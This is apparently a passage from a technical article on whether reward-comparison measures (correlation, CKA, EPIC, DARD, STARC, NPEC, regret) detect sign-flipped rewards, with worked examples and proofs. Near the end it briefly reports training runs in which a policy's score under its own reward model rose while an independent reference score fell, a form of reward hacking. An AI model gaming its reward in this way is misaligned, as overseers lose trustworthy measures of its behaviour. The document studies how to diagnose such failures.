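Some measures change under a joint flip. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs rewards to diagnose reward hacking, reports the overlap between the top 10% of responses under two rewards. Negating both rewards turns this into the overlap between the bottom 10%, which may be a different number. But an analyst whose code contains a joint flip sees only the second number and has nothing to compare it with.

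### Similarity scores that lose the sign

The table shows the second and third substitutions applied to $T$ and the learned reward $L = (3, -1, 1, -3)$, with all four responses weighted equally.

| Measure | $T$ and $L$ | $T$ and $-L$ | $-T$ and $-L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Regression fit, slope fixed at 1 | 0.60 | −2.60 | 0.60 |
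| Regression fit, free slope | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Squared correlation | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Linear centred kernel alignment | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of absolute gaps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The first three measures respond to a single flip and the other six do not. None of the nine responds to a joint flip.

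People often say that correlation is invariant under linear transformation. *The optimality of word lengths. Theoretical foundations and an empirical study* (2022), a paper on linguistics, points out that this is inaccurate and proves the exact rule,

$$r(aX + b,\; cY + d) = \frac{ac}{|a||c|}\, r(X, Y).$$

The fraction is $-1$ when exactly one of $a$ and $c$ is negative. Squaring the correlation or taking its absolute value removes that factor. Kendall's tau keeps the sign because it is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is $5/6 - 1/6$ here.

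A regression with a free slope predicts $T$ as $aL + b$, using the $a$ and $b$ that fit best. The best slope is 0.8 for $L$ and $-0.8$ for $-L$, so both give the same predictions and the same fit. Reporting the slope along with the fit would reveal the reversal. Fixing the slope at 1 treats the learned scores as predictions. The fit for $-L$ then falls to $-2.6$, far worse than predicting the average reward for every response.

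*Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced distance correlation, which starts from the absolute gap between the scores of every two responses. It puts these gaps in one table per reward, then centres each table by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average. The mean product of matching entries is then 2.25 for $T$ with $L$ and 3.25 for either reward with itself, so the distance correlation between $T$ and $L$ is $\sqrt{2.25/3.25} \approx 0.83$. Negating a reward leaves every absolute gap unchanged, so the sign is lost before any averaging.

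Distance correlation ignores sign by design, because Székely and colleagues wanted to detect any kind of dependence, including relationships that rise and then fall and so have no single direction. They describe the general construction as "a type of unsigned correlation". *The affinely invariant distance correlation* (2012) states that rescaling either variable by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves the value unchanged.

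Mantel's (1967) simpler measure correlates the two lists of gaps directly. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) traces its wide use in ecology and genetics. The six gaps are $(2, 4, 6, 2, 4, 2)$ for $T$ and $(4, 2, 6, 2, 2, 4)$ for $L$, and their correlation is 0.4.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one score reduces uncertainty about the other. Each of the four responses has a different score, so knowing $L$ identifies the response and therefore $T$, and the mutual information is 2 bits. Any reward without ties gives the same result, including $M = (1, -3, 3, -1)$, which has zero correlation with $T$.

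Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) comes from research on the internal activations of neural networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for judging whether two networks represent the same inputs similarly. With one score per response and both rewards centred on zero, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(x, y) = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2 \,\sum_i y_i^2} = r^2,$$

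which is $16^2/(20 \times 20) = 0.64$ here. Josse and Holmes state the same result for the RV coefficient, an older statistic that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes as identical to linear CKA on centred data.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that stays the same when activations are rotated or reflected, because such changes make no important difference to a network. For a single score, the only such change is multiplying by $-1$. The next layer of a network can learn to undo a minus sign in its input, but a training loop that maximises a reward has no step that does this. When a reward model has several outputs, reversing the sign of any subset of them is also a reflection, so CKA stays the same if a bug negates the harmlessness score but not the helpfulness score.

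A measure that can be negative may still fail to detect a flipped sign. Josse and Holmes describe a modified RV coefficient that drops each item's product with itself to reduce bias, and that can fall below zero. It is about $-0.15$ both for $T$ and $M$ and for $T$ and $-M$, so a negative value is not evidence of a reversal.

### What published comparisons use

Few published reward comparisons appear to rely on squared or absolute correlation, or on representation similarity. CKA normally compares representations, as in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), which applies it to language models. Papers that recover a reward from behaviour generally report signed correlations with the true reward. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score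 Matching* (2026) both used Pearson correlation and Spearman (rank) correlation. *IR³* also reports pairwise accuracy, which averages 85.8%.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses Pearson correlation because it stays the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, and these changes produce an equivalent reward. Squared correlation would also stay the same if the reward were multiplied by a negative number, even though the result is not equivalent.

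Signed values also allow more detailed checks. *MVR* (2026), which derives rewards from video, reports the fraction of trajectories on which its raw video-similarity signal correlates negatively with the task reward, which a squared measure could not show. The 2019 multi-agent paper tracked correlations during training and found that one method's rewards started close to the true rewards and then drifted away. If such a correlation fell below zero and kept falling, its square would rise, and the method would seem to be recovering.

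Even signed measures can mislead about the outcome of training, because they average over all responses. Suppose a reward puts the best of 100 responses first and the other 99 in reverse order. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the right order, so the pairwise accuracy is 2% and Kendall's tau is $-0.96$. Training can still succeed, because the top response is the right one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this type to prove that the true reward rises quickly, despite near-zero accuracy, if one good response scores far enough above the rest. A strongly negative tau is a good reason to suspect a reversal, but it does not prove that the reward favours the worst response.

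### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues' main result concerns the variance of a reward over the responses a policy currently gives. They write this variance as half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn responses. For $T$ with equal probabilities, the average squared gap is 10, so the variance is 5.

Low reward variance provably makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this lower bound tenfold. When all the likely responses get nearly equal scores, the reward barely favors any of them over the others.

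In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model was trained with several rewards on a common scale. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward, which was approximated by a strong reward model. One reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards with variances of up to 0.63.

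This makes variance useful for predicting speed but not direction, since squaring removes the sign of every gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which training pushes each response up or down by its probability times its advantage, plus effects from similar responses. Negating the reward negates every advantage. If the starting policy gives the four responses equal probability and none counts as similar to another, the pushes under $T$ are $(0.75, 0.25, -0.25, -0.75)$, and those under $-T$ have the same sizes and opposite signs. The expected training reward initially rises at 1.25 per unit of time in both cases (the sum of the squared pushes), but under $-T$ the true reward initially falls at that rate.

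The correlation of 0.83 with the true reward therefore depends on which rewards were in the experiment. All of them ranked more than half of the pairs correctly. A reversed copy of the highest-variance model would have had the same variance and would probably have made the policy worse. Razin and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with a published reward model, RM-Gemma-2B. It had the highest variance for every starting policy they tried and produced the largest gain in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate.

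Adding a signed measure to variance may not be enough to detect a flipped sign. Razin and colleagues found that an average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94. On a plain average, their highest-variance model scores about 0.64. Flipping the sign of its reward would change its accuracies from 66% and 63% to 34% and 37%, and lower the average to 0.49. Another model in the same experiment, with the correct sign and lower variance, also scores 0.49. The average hides the flipped model's below-50% accuracy, which would be an obvious warning by itself.

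Methods that find reward directions by variance have the same limitation. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) represent each preference pair as the chosen response's internal features minus the rejected one's. They find the directions along which these differences vary most and treat each direction as a reward. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" throughout the dataset negates every difference but leaves the directions unchanged, because they depend only on products of feature differences, in which the minus signs cancel. Luo and colleagues note that the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so both the direction and its negative need to be considered. On RewardBench, the top direction from one 2-billion-parameter model was 73.5% accurate, slightly above the 73.3% of a conventionally trained reward. With the opposite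 sign, it would score about 26.5%.

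## Distances between reward functions

A distance between two rewards should be small when training on either one would lead to similar behaviour. Raw differences between scores don't measure this well, because two rewards can differ by potential shaping or a positive multiplier and still rank every policy the same way. The main published distances therefore have three steps. The first is to canonicalise each reward, which means rewriting it in a standard form that removes irrelevant differences. The second is to normalise it, dividing by its size so that a positive multiplier has no effect. The third is to measure how far apart the results are.

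The earlier proof about joint flips showed that the first two steps preserve a minus sign. These distances can therefore detect when the sign of one reward function is flipped, but not when both are.

### EPIC

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Its standard form of a reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

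where $S$ and $S'$ are random states, chosen independently of each other, and $A$ is a random action. Suppose a designer has shaped $R$ with a potential $\Phi$, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. The second term then contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the third contributes $+\Phi(s)$, which cancels the shaping. Only averages of $\Phi$ remain, and these cancel one another. The last term also cancels any constant that the designer adds to every reward.

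EPIC next takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions (steps from one state to the next), called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.707 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Correlation ignores positive multipliers, so it takes care of the normalising step.

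In the four-response example, canonicalisation only subtracts the mean reward, which is already zero. The correlation of $T$ and $L$ is 0.8, so the EPIC distance is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$. For $T$ and $-L$ it is $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$. More generally, a single flip changes $\rho$ to $-\rho$, so

$$D(R_1,-R_2)^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2} = 1 - D(R_1,R_2)^2,$$

and a distance of $d$ becomes $\sqrt{1-d^2}$.

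Flipping the sign of one reward changes $d$ a lot when $d$ is small, but almost not at all when $d$ is near 0.707. For example, correlations of 0.05 and −0.05 give distances of 0.689 and 0.725. Sampling error can be small enough to detect a gap of that size. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC with 4,096 sampled transitions took 17 seconds and gave 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. But someone who sees only the 0.725 is unlikely to suspect a reversal, because it looks like the distance between two unrelated rewards.

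Canonicalisation can also determine whether a comparison detects a flip at all. A simpler baseline in the same paper skips canonicalisation and applies the distance formula to the correlation between whole-episode returns. According to the paper, shaping can push this baseline to almost any value when episodes start in different states. For example, suppose episodes start equally often in state X or state Y, and each earns 1 if it goes well and −1 if it goes badly. The designers add shaping with a potential of 10 at X and 0 elsewhere, and a bug negates the task reward but not the shaping. The baseline distance between the intended and flipped rewards is then small, because the shaping they share varies much more than the task reward.

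| Episode | Correct return | Return with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| From X, goes well | −9 | −11 |
| From X, goes badly | −11 | −9 |
| From Y, goes well | 1 | −1 |
| From Y, goes badly | −1 | 1 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.92, which gives a distance of only 0.20, even though the second reward gives the bad episode a higher return from either starting state. EPIC removes the shaping first and gives a distance of 1.

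### DARD and the choice of transitions

EPIC chooses $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it asks for the reward of transitions that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward may handle such a case sensibly, but a learned reward has never seen anything like it and its output there is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic next states:

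$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The last term can still pair an $S'$ with an $S''$ that cannot follow it, but the two states are usually close. Like EPIC's, this canonicalisation removes potential shaping, and DARD then uses the same correlation formula as EPIC. Flipping the sign of one reward therefore also turns a DARD distance of $d$ into $\sqrt{1-d^2}$.

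An experiment by Wulfe and colleagues shows how much this can matter for detecting a flip. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and a neural network learned a shaped version of the true reward. The learned reward was good, since a policy trained on it earned 12.0 per episode, compared with 9.6 for a policy trained on the unshaped true reward. Yet on transitions from a random policy, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, a correlation of only about 0.05. Reversing the learned reward would have changed the EPIC distance to about 0.724. The DARD distance was 0.028, and a reversal would have changed it to almost exactly 1. The high EPIC distance came mostly from the impossible transitions, since a network that had also trained on them had an EPIC distance of 0.014.

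DARD compares each transition with others that start nearby, so when all of those have nearly the same reward, errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues saw this in robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards. Such errors would typically pull the correlation towards zero, where a flipped sign is hardest to detect.

Both distances also depend on the coverage distribution, which can hide a partial flip. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tested a reward called Mirage in a maze. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it was higher than at the real one. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy, which rarely reached the false goal, and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on transitions from a mixture of the two policies,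 which got past the wall and then wandered. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. A reward reversed only in a rarely visited region could go undetected in the same way.

A distance above 0.707 means that the correlation is negative, but this doesn't prove there was a sign error. In the same maze, one method that learns rewards from demonstrations produced a reward with EPIC distances of 0.776, 0.930 and 0.894 under the three coverage distributions, which correspond to correlations of about −0.20, −0.73 and −0.60. New policies trained on this reward did as badly as those trained on Mirage, but the policy trained alongside the reward did well, with a return of −5.05. The paper's interpretation is that the reward was reasonable on the transitions that policy visited but failed to carry over to others. The high distances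 correctly indicated a bad reward, though the cause was probably not a sign error.

### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances rather than a single one. Skalse and colleagues let the user choose a canonicalisation $c$, a norm $n$ to divide by, and a final metric $m$:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, the division is skipped. The canonicalisation must remove potential shaping and also the reshuffling of reward among an action's possible next states, which EPIC and DARD leave in. One that does both is

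$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's real probabilities and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy $\pi$ expects from state $s$. Averaging over $S'$ removes the reshuffling. Shaping changes $V^\pi(s)$ by $-\Phi(s)$, so the two $V$ terms remove the shaping. Any fixed policy will do, and a uniformly random one is convenient.

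In the four-response example, this again only subtracts the mean. With the L2 (Euclidean) norm for both $n$ and $m$, the distance is twice the EPIC distance. It is 0.632 between $T$ and $L$ and 1.897 between $T$ and $-L$, out of a maximum of 2.

The choice of norm affects which rewards the distance can tell apart. If $n$ and $m$ both use the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, $T$ is 0.5 from $L$ and 1.5 from $-L$. But $T$ is also 1.5 from $M = (1,-3,3,-1)$, which has zero correlation with it, so this version cannot distinguish an unrelated reward from a reversed copy of an imperfect one. With the L∞ norm, which takes the largest absolute value, $-L$ and $-T$ are both at the maximum distance of 2 from $T$. The angle between the canonical rewards is also a permitted metric and perhaps the easiest to interpret, because a flip turns an angle of $\theta$ into $180° - \theta$. The angle from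 $T$ is 37° for $L$, 90° for $M$ and 143° for $-L$.

### The nearest-point distance

Another way to ignore irrelevant differences is to search through all the harmless rewritings of one reward for the version closest to the other. This is the idea behind NPEC (Nearest Point in Equivalence Class), a baseline in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first computes

$$D^U(R_A,R_B) = \inf_{\lambda>0,\;F} \big\|\lambda R_A + F - R_B\big\|,$$

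where $F$ can be any potential shaping, and then divides by $D^U(0,R_B)$, the score of a reward that is zero everywhere. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The requirement that $\lambda$ be positive prevents NPEC from simply undoing a reversal. If negative values were allowed, it would fit $-L$ to $T$ as well as it fits $L$, just like a regression with a free slope. But because they are not allowed, the best it can do with a reversed reward is to shrink it towards nothing. For $R_A = -R$ and $R_B = R$, the size of the difference is

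$$\|-\lambda R + F - R\| = (1+\lambda)\left\|\frac{F}{1+\lambda} - R\right\| \;\ge\; (1+\lambda)\,D^U(0,R).$$

The inequality holds because $F/(1+\lambda)$ is a potential shaping, and $D^U(0,R)$ is the smallest distance from any potential shaping to $R$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the best choice of $F$ brings the left side down to $D^U(0,R)$. Dividing this limit by $D^U(0,R)$ gives the flipped reward a score of 1, the same as the zero reward, so NPEC cannot distinguish between them.

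In the four-response example, the multiple of $L$ closest to $T$ in L2 norm is $0.8L$. It differs from $T$ by $(0.6, 1.8, -1.8, -0.6)$, whose norm is 0.6 times that of $T$. The other columns compare $T$ with the unrelated reward $M$, the reversed learned reward and the reversed true reward.

| Distance from $T$ | $L$ | $M$ | $-L$ | $-T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC or DARD | 0.316 | 0.707 | 0.949 | 1 |
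| STARC, L2 norms | 0.632 | 1.414 | 1.897 | 2 |
| STARC, L1 norms | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| STARC, L∞ norms | 0.667 | 1.333 | 2 | 2 |
| NPEC, L2 norm | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the L2 norm, NPEC equals $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ when the correlation $\rho$ between the rewards is positive and 1 otherwise. If $\rho = 0.8$, flipping the sign of one reward raises NPEC from 0.6 to 1, but a value of 1 could also mean that the rewards are uncorrelated.

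NPEC distances near 1 are common in practice. In a small grid world, the exact NPEC distances from one hand-written reward to the others were all between 0.98 and 1.0, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.0. In larger tasks, NPEC relies on gradient descent, which can stop far from the best fit and produce estimates above the theoretical maximum of 1. Such an estimate is a sign of a failed search rather than a reversed reward. For example, a reward learned from preferences in the maze had an NPEC estimate of 1.33 on expert transitions, yet policies trained on it did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

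### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that tie a distance to its consequences for policies. A distance is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left side is the return, measured by $R_1$, that an agent loses by choosing between policies according to $R_2$. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies.

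No sound distance can give a reward and its reversal a value of zero. To see why, take any $R$ that does not treat all policies alike, and set $R_1 = R$ and $R_2 = -R$. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy under $R$ and $\pi_2$ the worst. The reversed reward prefers $\pi_2$, so the inequality applies, and its left side is the whole gap between best and worst. Dividing both sides by that gap leaves

$$1 \le U \cdot d(R,-R).$$

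So $d(R,-R)$ must be at least $1/U$, and the same minimum applies to every such reward in that environment. This rules out any distance built from squared correlation, distance correlation or centred kernel alignment.

Giving every reversal a positive value is not enough, however. The plain L2 distance between a reward and its reversal shrinks with the reward's scale, while the loss remains the full range, so no $U$ works for all rewards. For example, the distance between $0.01T$ and its reversal is 0.09, a fifth of the 0.45 between $T$ and the equivalent reward $1.1T$.

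EPIC also fails the soundness test, although it gives $R$ and $-R$ a distance of 1. The proof starts with a reward and its negation, scales both down, and adds the same large redistribution of reward among next states to each. This shared addition brings the two rewards close together under EPIC without changing how either one ranks policies.

In a small example, an agent chooses action a or b, and then a fair coin toss ends the episode in heads or tails. The correct reward is 1 for a and −1 for b, plus 10 for heads and −10 for tails. A sign error reverses the sign of the reward for the action but not for the coin toss.

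| Action and coin | Correct reward | Action part reversed | Coin part reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, heads | 11 | 9 | −9 |
| a, tails | −9 | −11 | 11 |
| b, heads | 9 | 11 | −11 |
| b, tails | −11 | −9 | 9 |

The agent cannot influence the coin, so the reward in the third column reverses the agent's preference, even though its correlation with the correct reward is 0.98. If EPIC uses these four transitions as its coverage distribution and draws its random states from the two outcomes, the distance is about 0.10. DARD gives the same value. STARC with L2 norms averages over the coin first and gives its maximum distance, 2.

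The last column shows the opposite mistake. Reversing the sign of the coin reward does not change which action is better, but the correlation falls to −0.98 and the EPIC distance rises to 0.995, which looks like an almost perfect reversal. The STARC distance is 0.

Completeness rules out such false alarms. A distance is complete if a large value guarantees that, for some pair of policies, following $R_2$ would lose a large fraction of the range under $R_1$. All STARC distances are both sound and complete, and EPIC is neither. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, so no other such distance can differ fundamentally from STARC. These constants can still be large or small, as the differences between norms in the example suggest.

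EPIC can be defended because it is meant to work for every environment, while STARC describes only one. If the agent later found a way to control the coin, the reward for heads would dominate its choices. The correct reward and the one with the reversed action would then lead to similar behaviour, and EPIC's distance of 0.10 would be a fair summary. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* points out that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect. STARC is usually more relevant for checking a training run, since the environment is known. The issue does not arise for a language model that writes a single response, because the response fully determines the outcome.

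### Tests in random environments and on a robot arm

Skalse and colleagues compared over 200 distances on small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each of 49,152 pairs of rewards, they computed how much return the best policy for one reward would lose under the other, as a fraction of the range of returns, and averaged the two directions. The table shows how strongly each distance correlated with this loss.

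| Distance | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Plain L2, no canonicalising or normalising | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, L2 norms | 0.856 |
| STARC, L1 norms | 0.873 |

Bad combinations did much worse. EPIC's canonicalisation with two mismatched versions of the L∞ norm had a correlation of only 0.052.

These results provide little evidence about whether a distance detects flips, so the case that STARC does rests on the proofs. The researchers generated two random rewards and moved from the first to the second in 16 equal steps, comparing the first reward with the result of each step. Two such random rewards are nearly always close to uncorrelated, so the pairs ranged from almost identical to roughly unrelated, with few if any clear reversals. Over that range, the squared correlation falls whenever the correlation falls, so a sign-blind distance such as $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$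 would have ordered the pairs almost the same way as a signed one and might have scored about as well.

The second experiment, on the simulated robot arm mentioned earlier, did include a reversal. In this task, called Reacher, the arm has to touch a target. The researchers used a STARC distance based on L2 norms. Because the states and actions are continuous, they had to estimate the distance from samples and train a neural network to approximate $V^\pi$. The last column converts each estimate $d$ to the correlation it implies, $1 - d^2/2$.

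| Reward compared with the original | True distance | Estimate | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.897 | 0.60 |
| Added second, less important target | not given | 1.257 | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.378 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, and Skalse and colleagues don't consider the errors a problem for ranking rewards. They suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That would explain the error for the shaped copy, but the estimate for the negated reward is too small. Both errors more likely arise because separate errors in the two canonical rewards move the correlation towards zero, whether it is positive or negative.

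This makes flips harder to detect. The scores of a perfect copy and a perfect reversal should differ by 2, but here they differ by 0.81. An analyst who expects a correct reward to score near 0 would reject the shaped copy, and one who expects a reversed reward to score near 2 might accept the negated copy as merely poor. Flips are even harder to detect in imperfect rewards. The reward with a second target still gives most of its weight to the original one, but it scores only 0.12 below the random reward. If a flip simply changed the sign of its implied correlation, the reversed version would score about 1.56, or 0.18 above the random reward. Estimates like these are easier to interpret next to the results for a shaped copy and a negated copy from the same procedure, because those results show where the two extremes fall with the errors included.

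### Distances from 2025

More recent proposals mostly change the first step, canonicalisation, or replace the general-purpose distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) introduces a distance called SRRD and compares it with EPIC, DARD and a direct comparison that skips canonicalisation. When two rewards differed only by potential shaping, SRRD did best, followed by DARD, EPIC and the direct comparison. All four got worse as the researchers added random noise to the shaped rewards, and with severe noise canonicalisation no longer gave any advantage. Better canonicalisation can therefore reveal a reward's sign when shaping has obscured it, but not when severe noise has.

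*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes an alignment metric for practitioners and uses the way a reward ranks distributions of trajectories (complete courses of action). Negating a reward reverses this ranking, so a metric that counts agreements between two rewards' rankings responds when only one of the rewards is negated.

Another approach measures the harm that a wrong reward does in a particular use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines a loss for each application, and whether the loss responds to the sign depends on the application. For planning, the loss is the difference in return between the best policy and the chosen one. In the four-response example, planning with $L$ leads to response A and a loss of 0, while planning with $-L$ leads to D and a loss of 6, the largest possible. The loss clearly shows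 the flip, but it doesn't show that $L$ has B and C in the wrong order.

For imitation, the loss is the absolute difference between the return of the policy $\bar\pi$ that the agent should copy and the return of the policy $x$ that it actually follows,

$$\big|J^{\bar\pi}(r) - J^{x}(r)\big|.$$

Negating $r$ negates both returns and leaves this value unchanged. If the agent should always answer B but always answers C, the loss is 2 under both $T$ and $-T$. Lazzati and Metelli also consider estimating how much better one policy is than another, where the loss is the error in the estimated difference. That loss depends on the reward's sign. If the true difference is 3 and a reversed reward leads to an estimate of −3, the loss is 6.

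## Regret statistics

Regret compares two rewards through a policy, whereas a distance compares them directly. Researchers train a policy on one reward and measure how much return it loses under the other. A sign error affects each of the three parts of a regret figure differently: the reward that trained the policy, the reward that scores it, and the normaliser, which researchers divide the loss by to get a figure between 0 and 1.

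### The complement rule

If $R$ is the scoring reward, the normalised regret of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) = \frac{\max J_R - J_R(\pi)}{\max J_R - \min J_R},$$

which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. The scoring reward enters every term. The training reward matters only because it determined $\pi$.

Under $-R$, the best return is $-\min J_R$ and the worst is $-\max J_R$. The normaliser becomes $-\min J_R + \max J_R$, the same number as before. Skalse and colleagues prove that this range is a norm on canonicalised rewards, so it cannot depend on the sign. The numerator does change:

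$$\mathrm{Reg}_{-R}(\pi) = \frac{-\min J_R + J_R(\pi)}{\max J_R - \min J_R} = 1 - \mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi).$$

The rule applies when the policy stays the same and only the scoring reward changes sign. Reversing the training reward produces a different policy, whose regret could be almost anything. In the four-response example, $T = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ has a range of 6, so the earlier planning losses of 0 for $L$ and 6 for $-L$ become regrets of 0 and 1. The reward model $K = (1, 3, -1, -3)$ swaps the rewards of A and B. Without a KL penalty, its policy always gives B and has a regret of 0.33. Reversing the scoring reward changes that regret to 0.67, but reversing the training reward makes the policy give D, for a regret of 1.

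A policy that picks uniformly among the four responses has a regret of 0.5 under both $T$ and $-T$, so its regret is no help in detecting a reversed scoring reward. But if D's true reward were $-30$, the uniform policy would have a regret of 0.30, which looks like the result of fairly successful training. The uniform policy's regret is therefore worth reporting next to the trained policy's.

The choice of normaliser can also make a reversal look small. Skalse and colleagues prove a bound for EPIC on the loss relative to the L2 norm of the reward, not the range of returns. In the earlier coin-toss example, reversing the action part of the reward makes the agent choose b and lose 2, which is the whole range. The L2 norm of the correct reward is about 20, because it includes the large coin rewards that the agent cannot influence, so dividing the loss by the norm gives 0.10 instead of the 1 obtained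 by dividing by the range.

For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) takes the best and worst returns only over policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model. The reward does not affect which policies are within that limit, so the normaliser is still the same for $R$ and $-R$ and the complement rule still holds.

### Cases in which regret hides a flip

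A policy that is optimal for its training reward has zero regret when the same reward scores it. "Always D" has zero regret under $-L$, just as "always A" has under $L$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a construction that shows how little such a zero means. For any policy at all, they define a reward that pays 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The policy is optimal for this reward, so its regret is zero. Under the negative of the reward, the same behaviour loses 1 at every step, the most it could lose. (A footnote gives this regret as $-1$ per step. That is presumably a sign slip, since regret as the paper defines it cannot be negative.)

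In real training runs, a policy's score under its own reward can rise while an independent score falls. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy's rating by the reward model that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar run on medical questions, where the proxy score rose to 72% while the reference score fell from a peak of 31.2%. Neither run used a reversed reward, but training on one could produce the same rise in a policy's score under its own reward.

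A joint flip also hides the error. If the training code uses $-L$ and the evaluation code uses $-T$, the policy gives D, which gets the maximum evaluation score of 3, so its regret is 0. A joint flip leaves the distances covered earlier exactly unchanged. It can change the regret of a trained policy, but not in a way that raises suspicion. With $K$, correct code gives a regret of 0.33, while a joint flip gives 0 because D is the best response under both $-K$ and $-T$. The bug therefore makes the reward model look better than it is.

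The absolute difference in return between two policies stays the same when the reward used to score them is negated. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a common measure of this kind called expected value difference, which is the absolute difference in true return between the optimal policy for the true reward and the optimal policy for the learned reward. Reversing the learned reward changes this measure, from 2 to 6 for $K$. But if only the code that computes the returns has the wrong sign, the difference between "always A" and "always B" is still 2. Without the absolute value, the wrong sign would make it $-2$. A clearly negative difference would reveal the bug, because no policy can beat the optimal one.

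Averaging regret over many rewards can also hide the sign. By the complement rule, any policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ average exactly 0.5. If a test set contains the negative of every reward in it, then every policy has an average regret of 0.5, including the best, worst and random policies for any particular reward.

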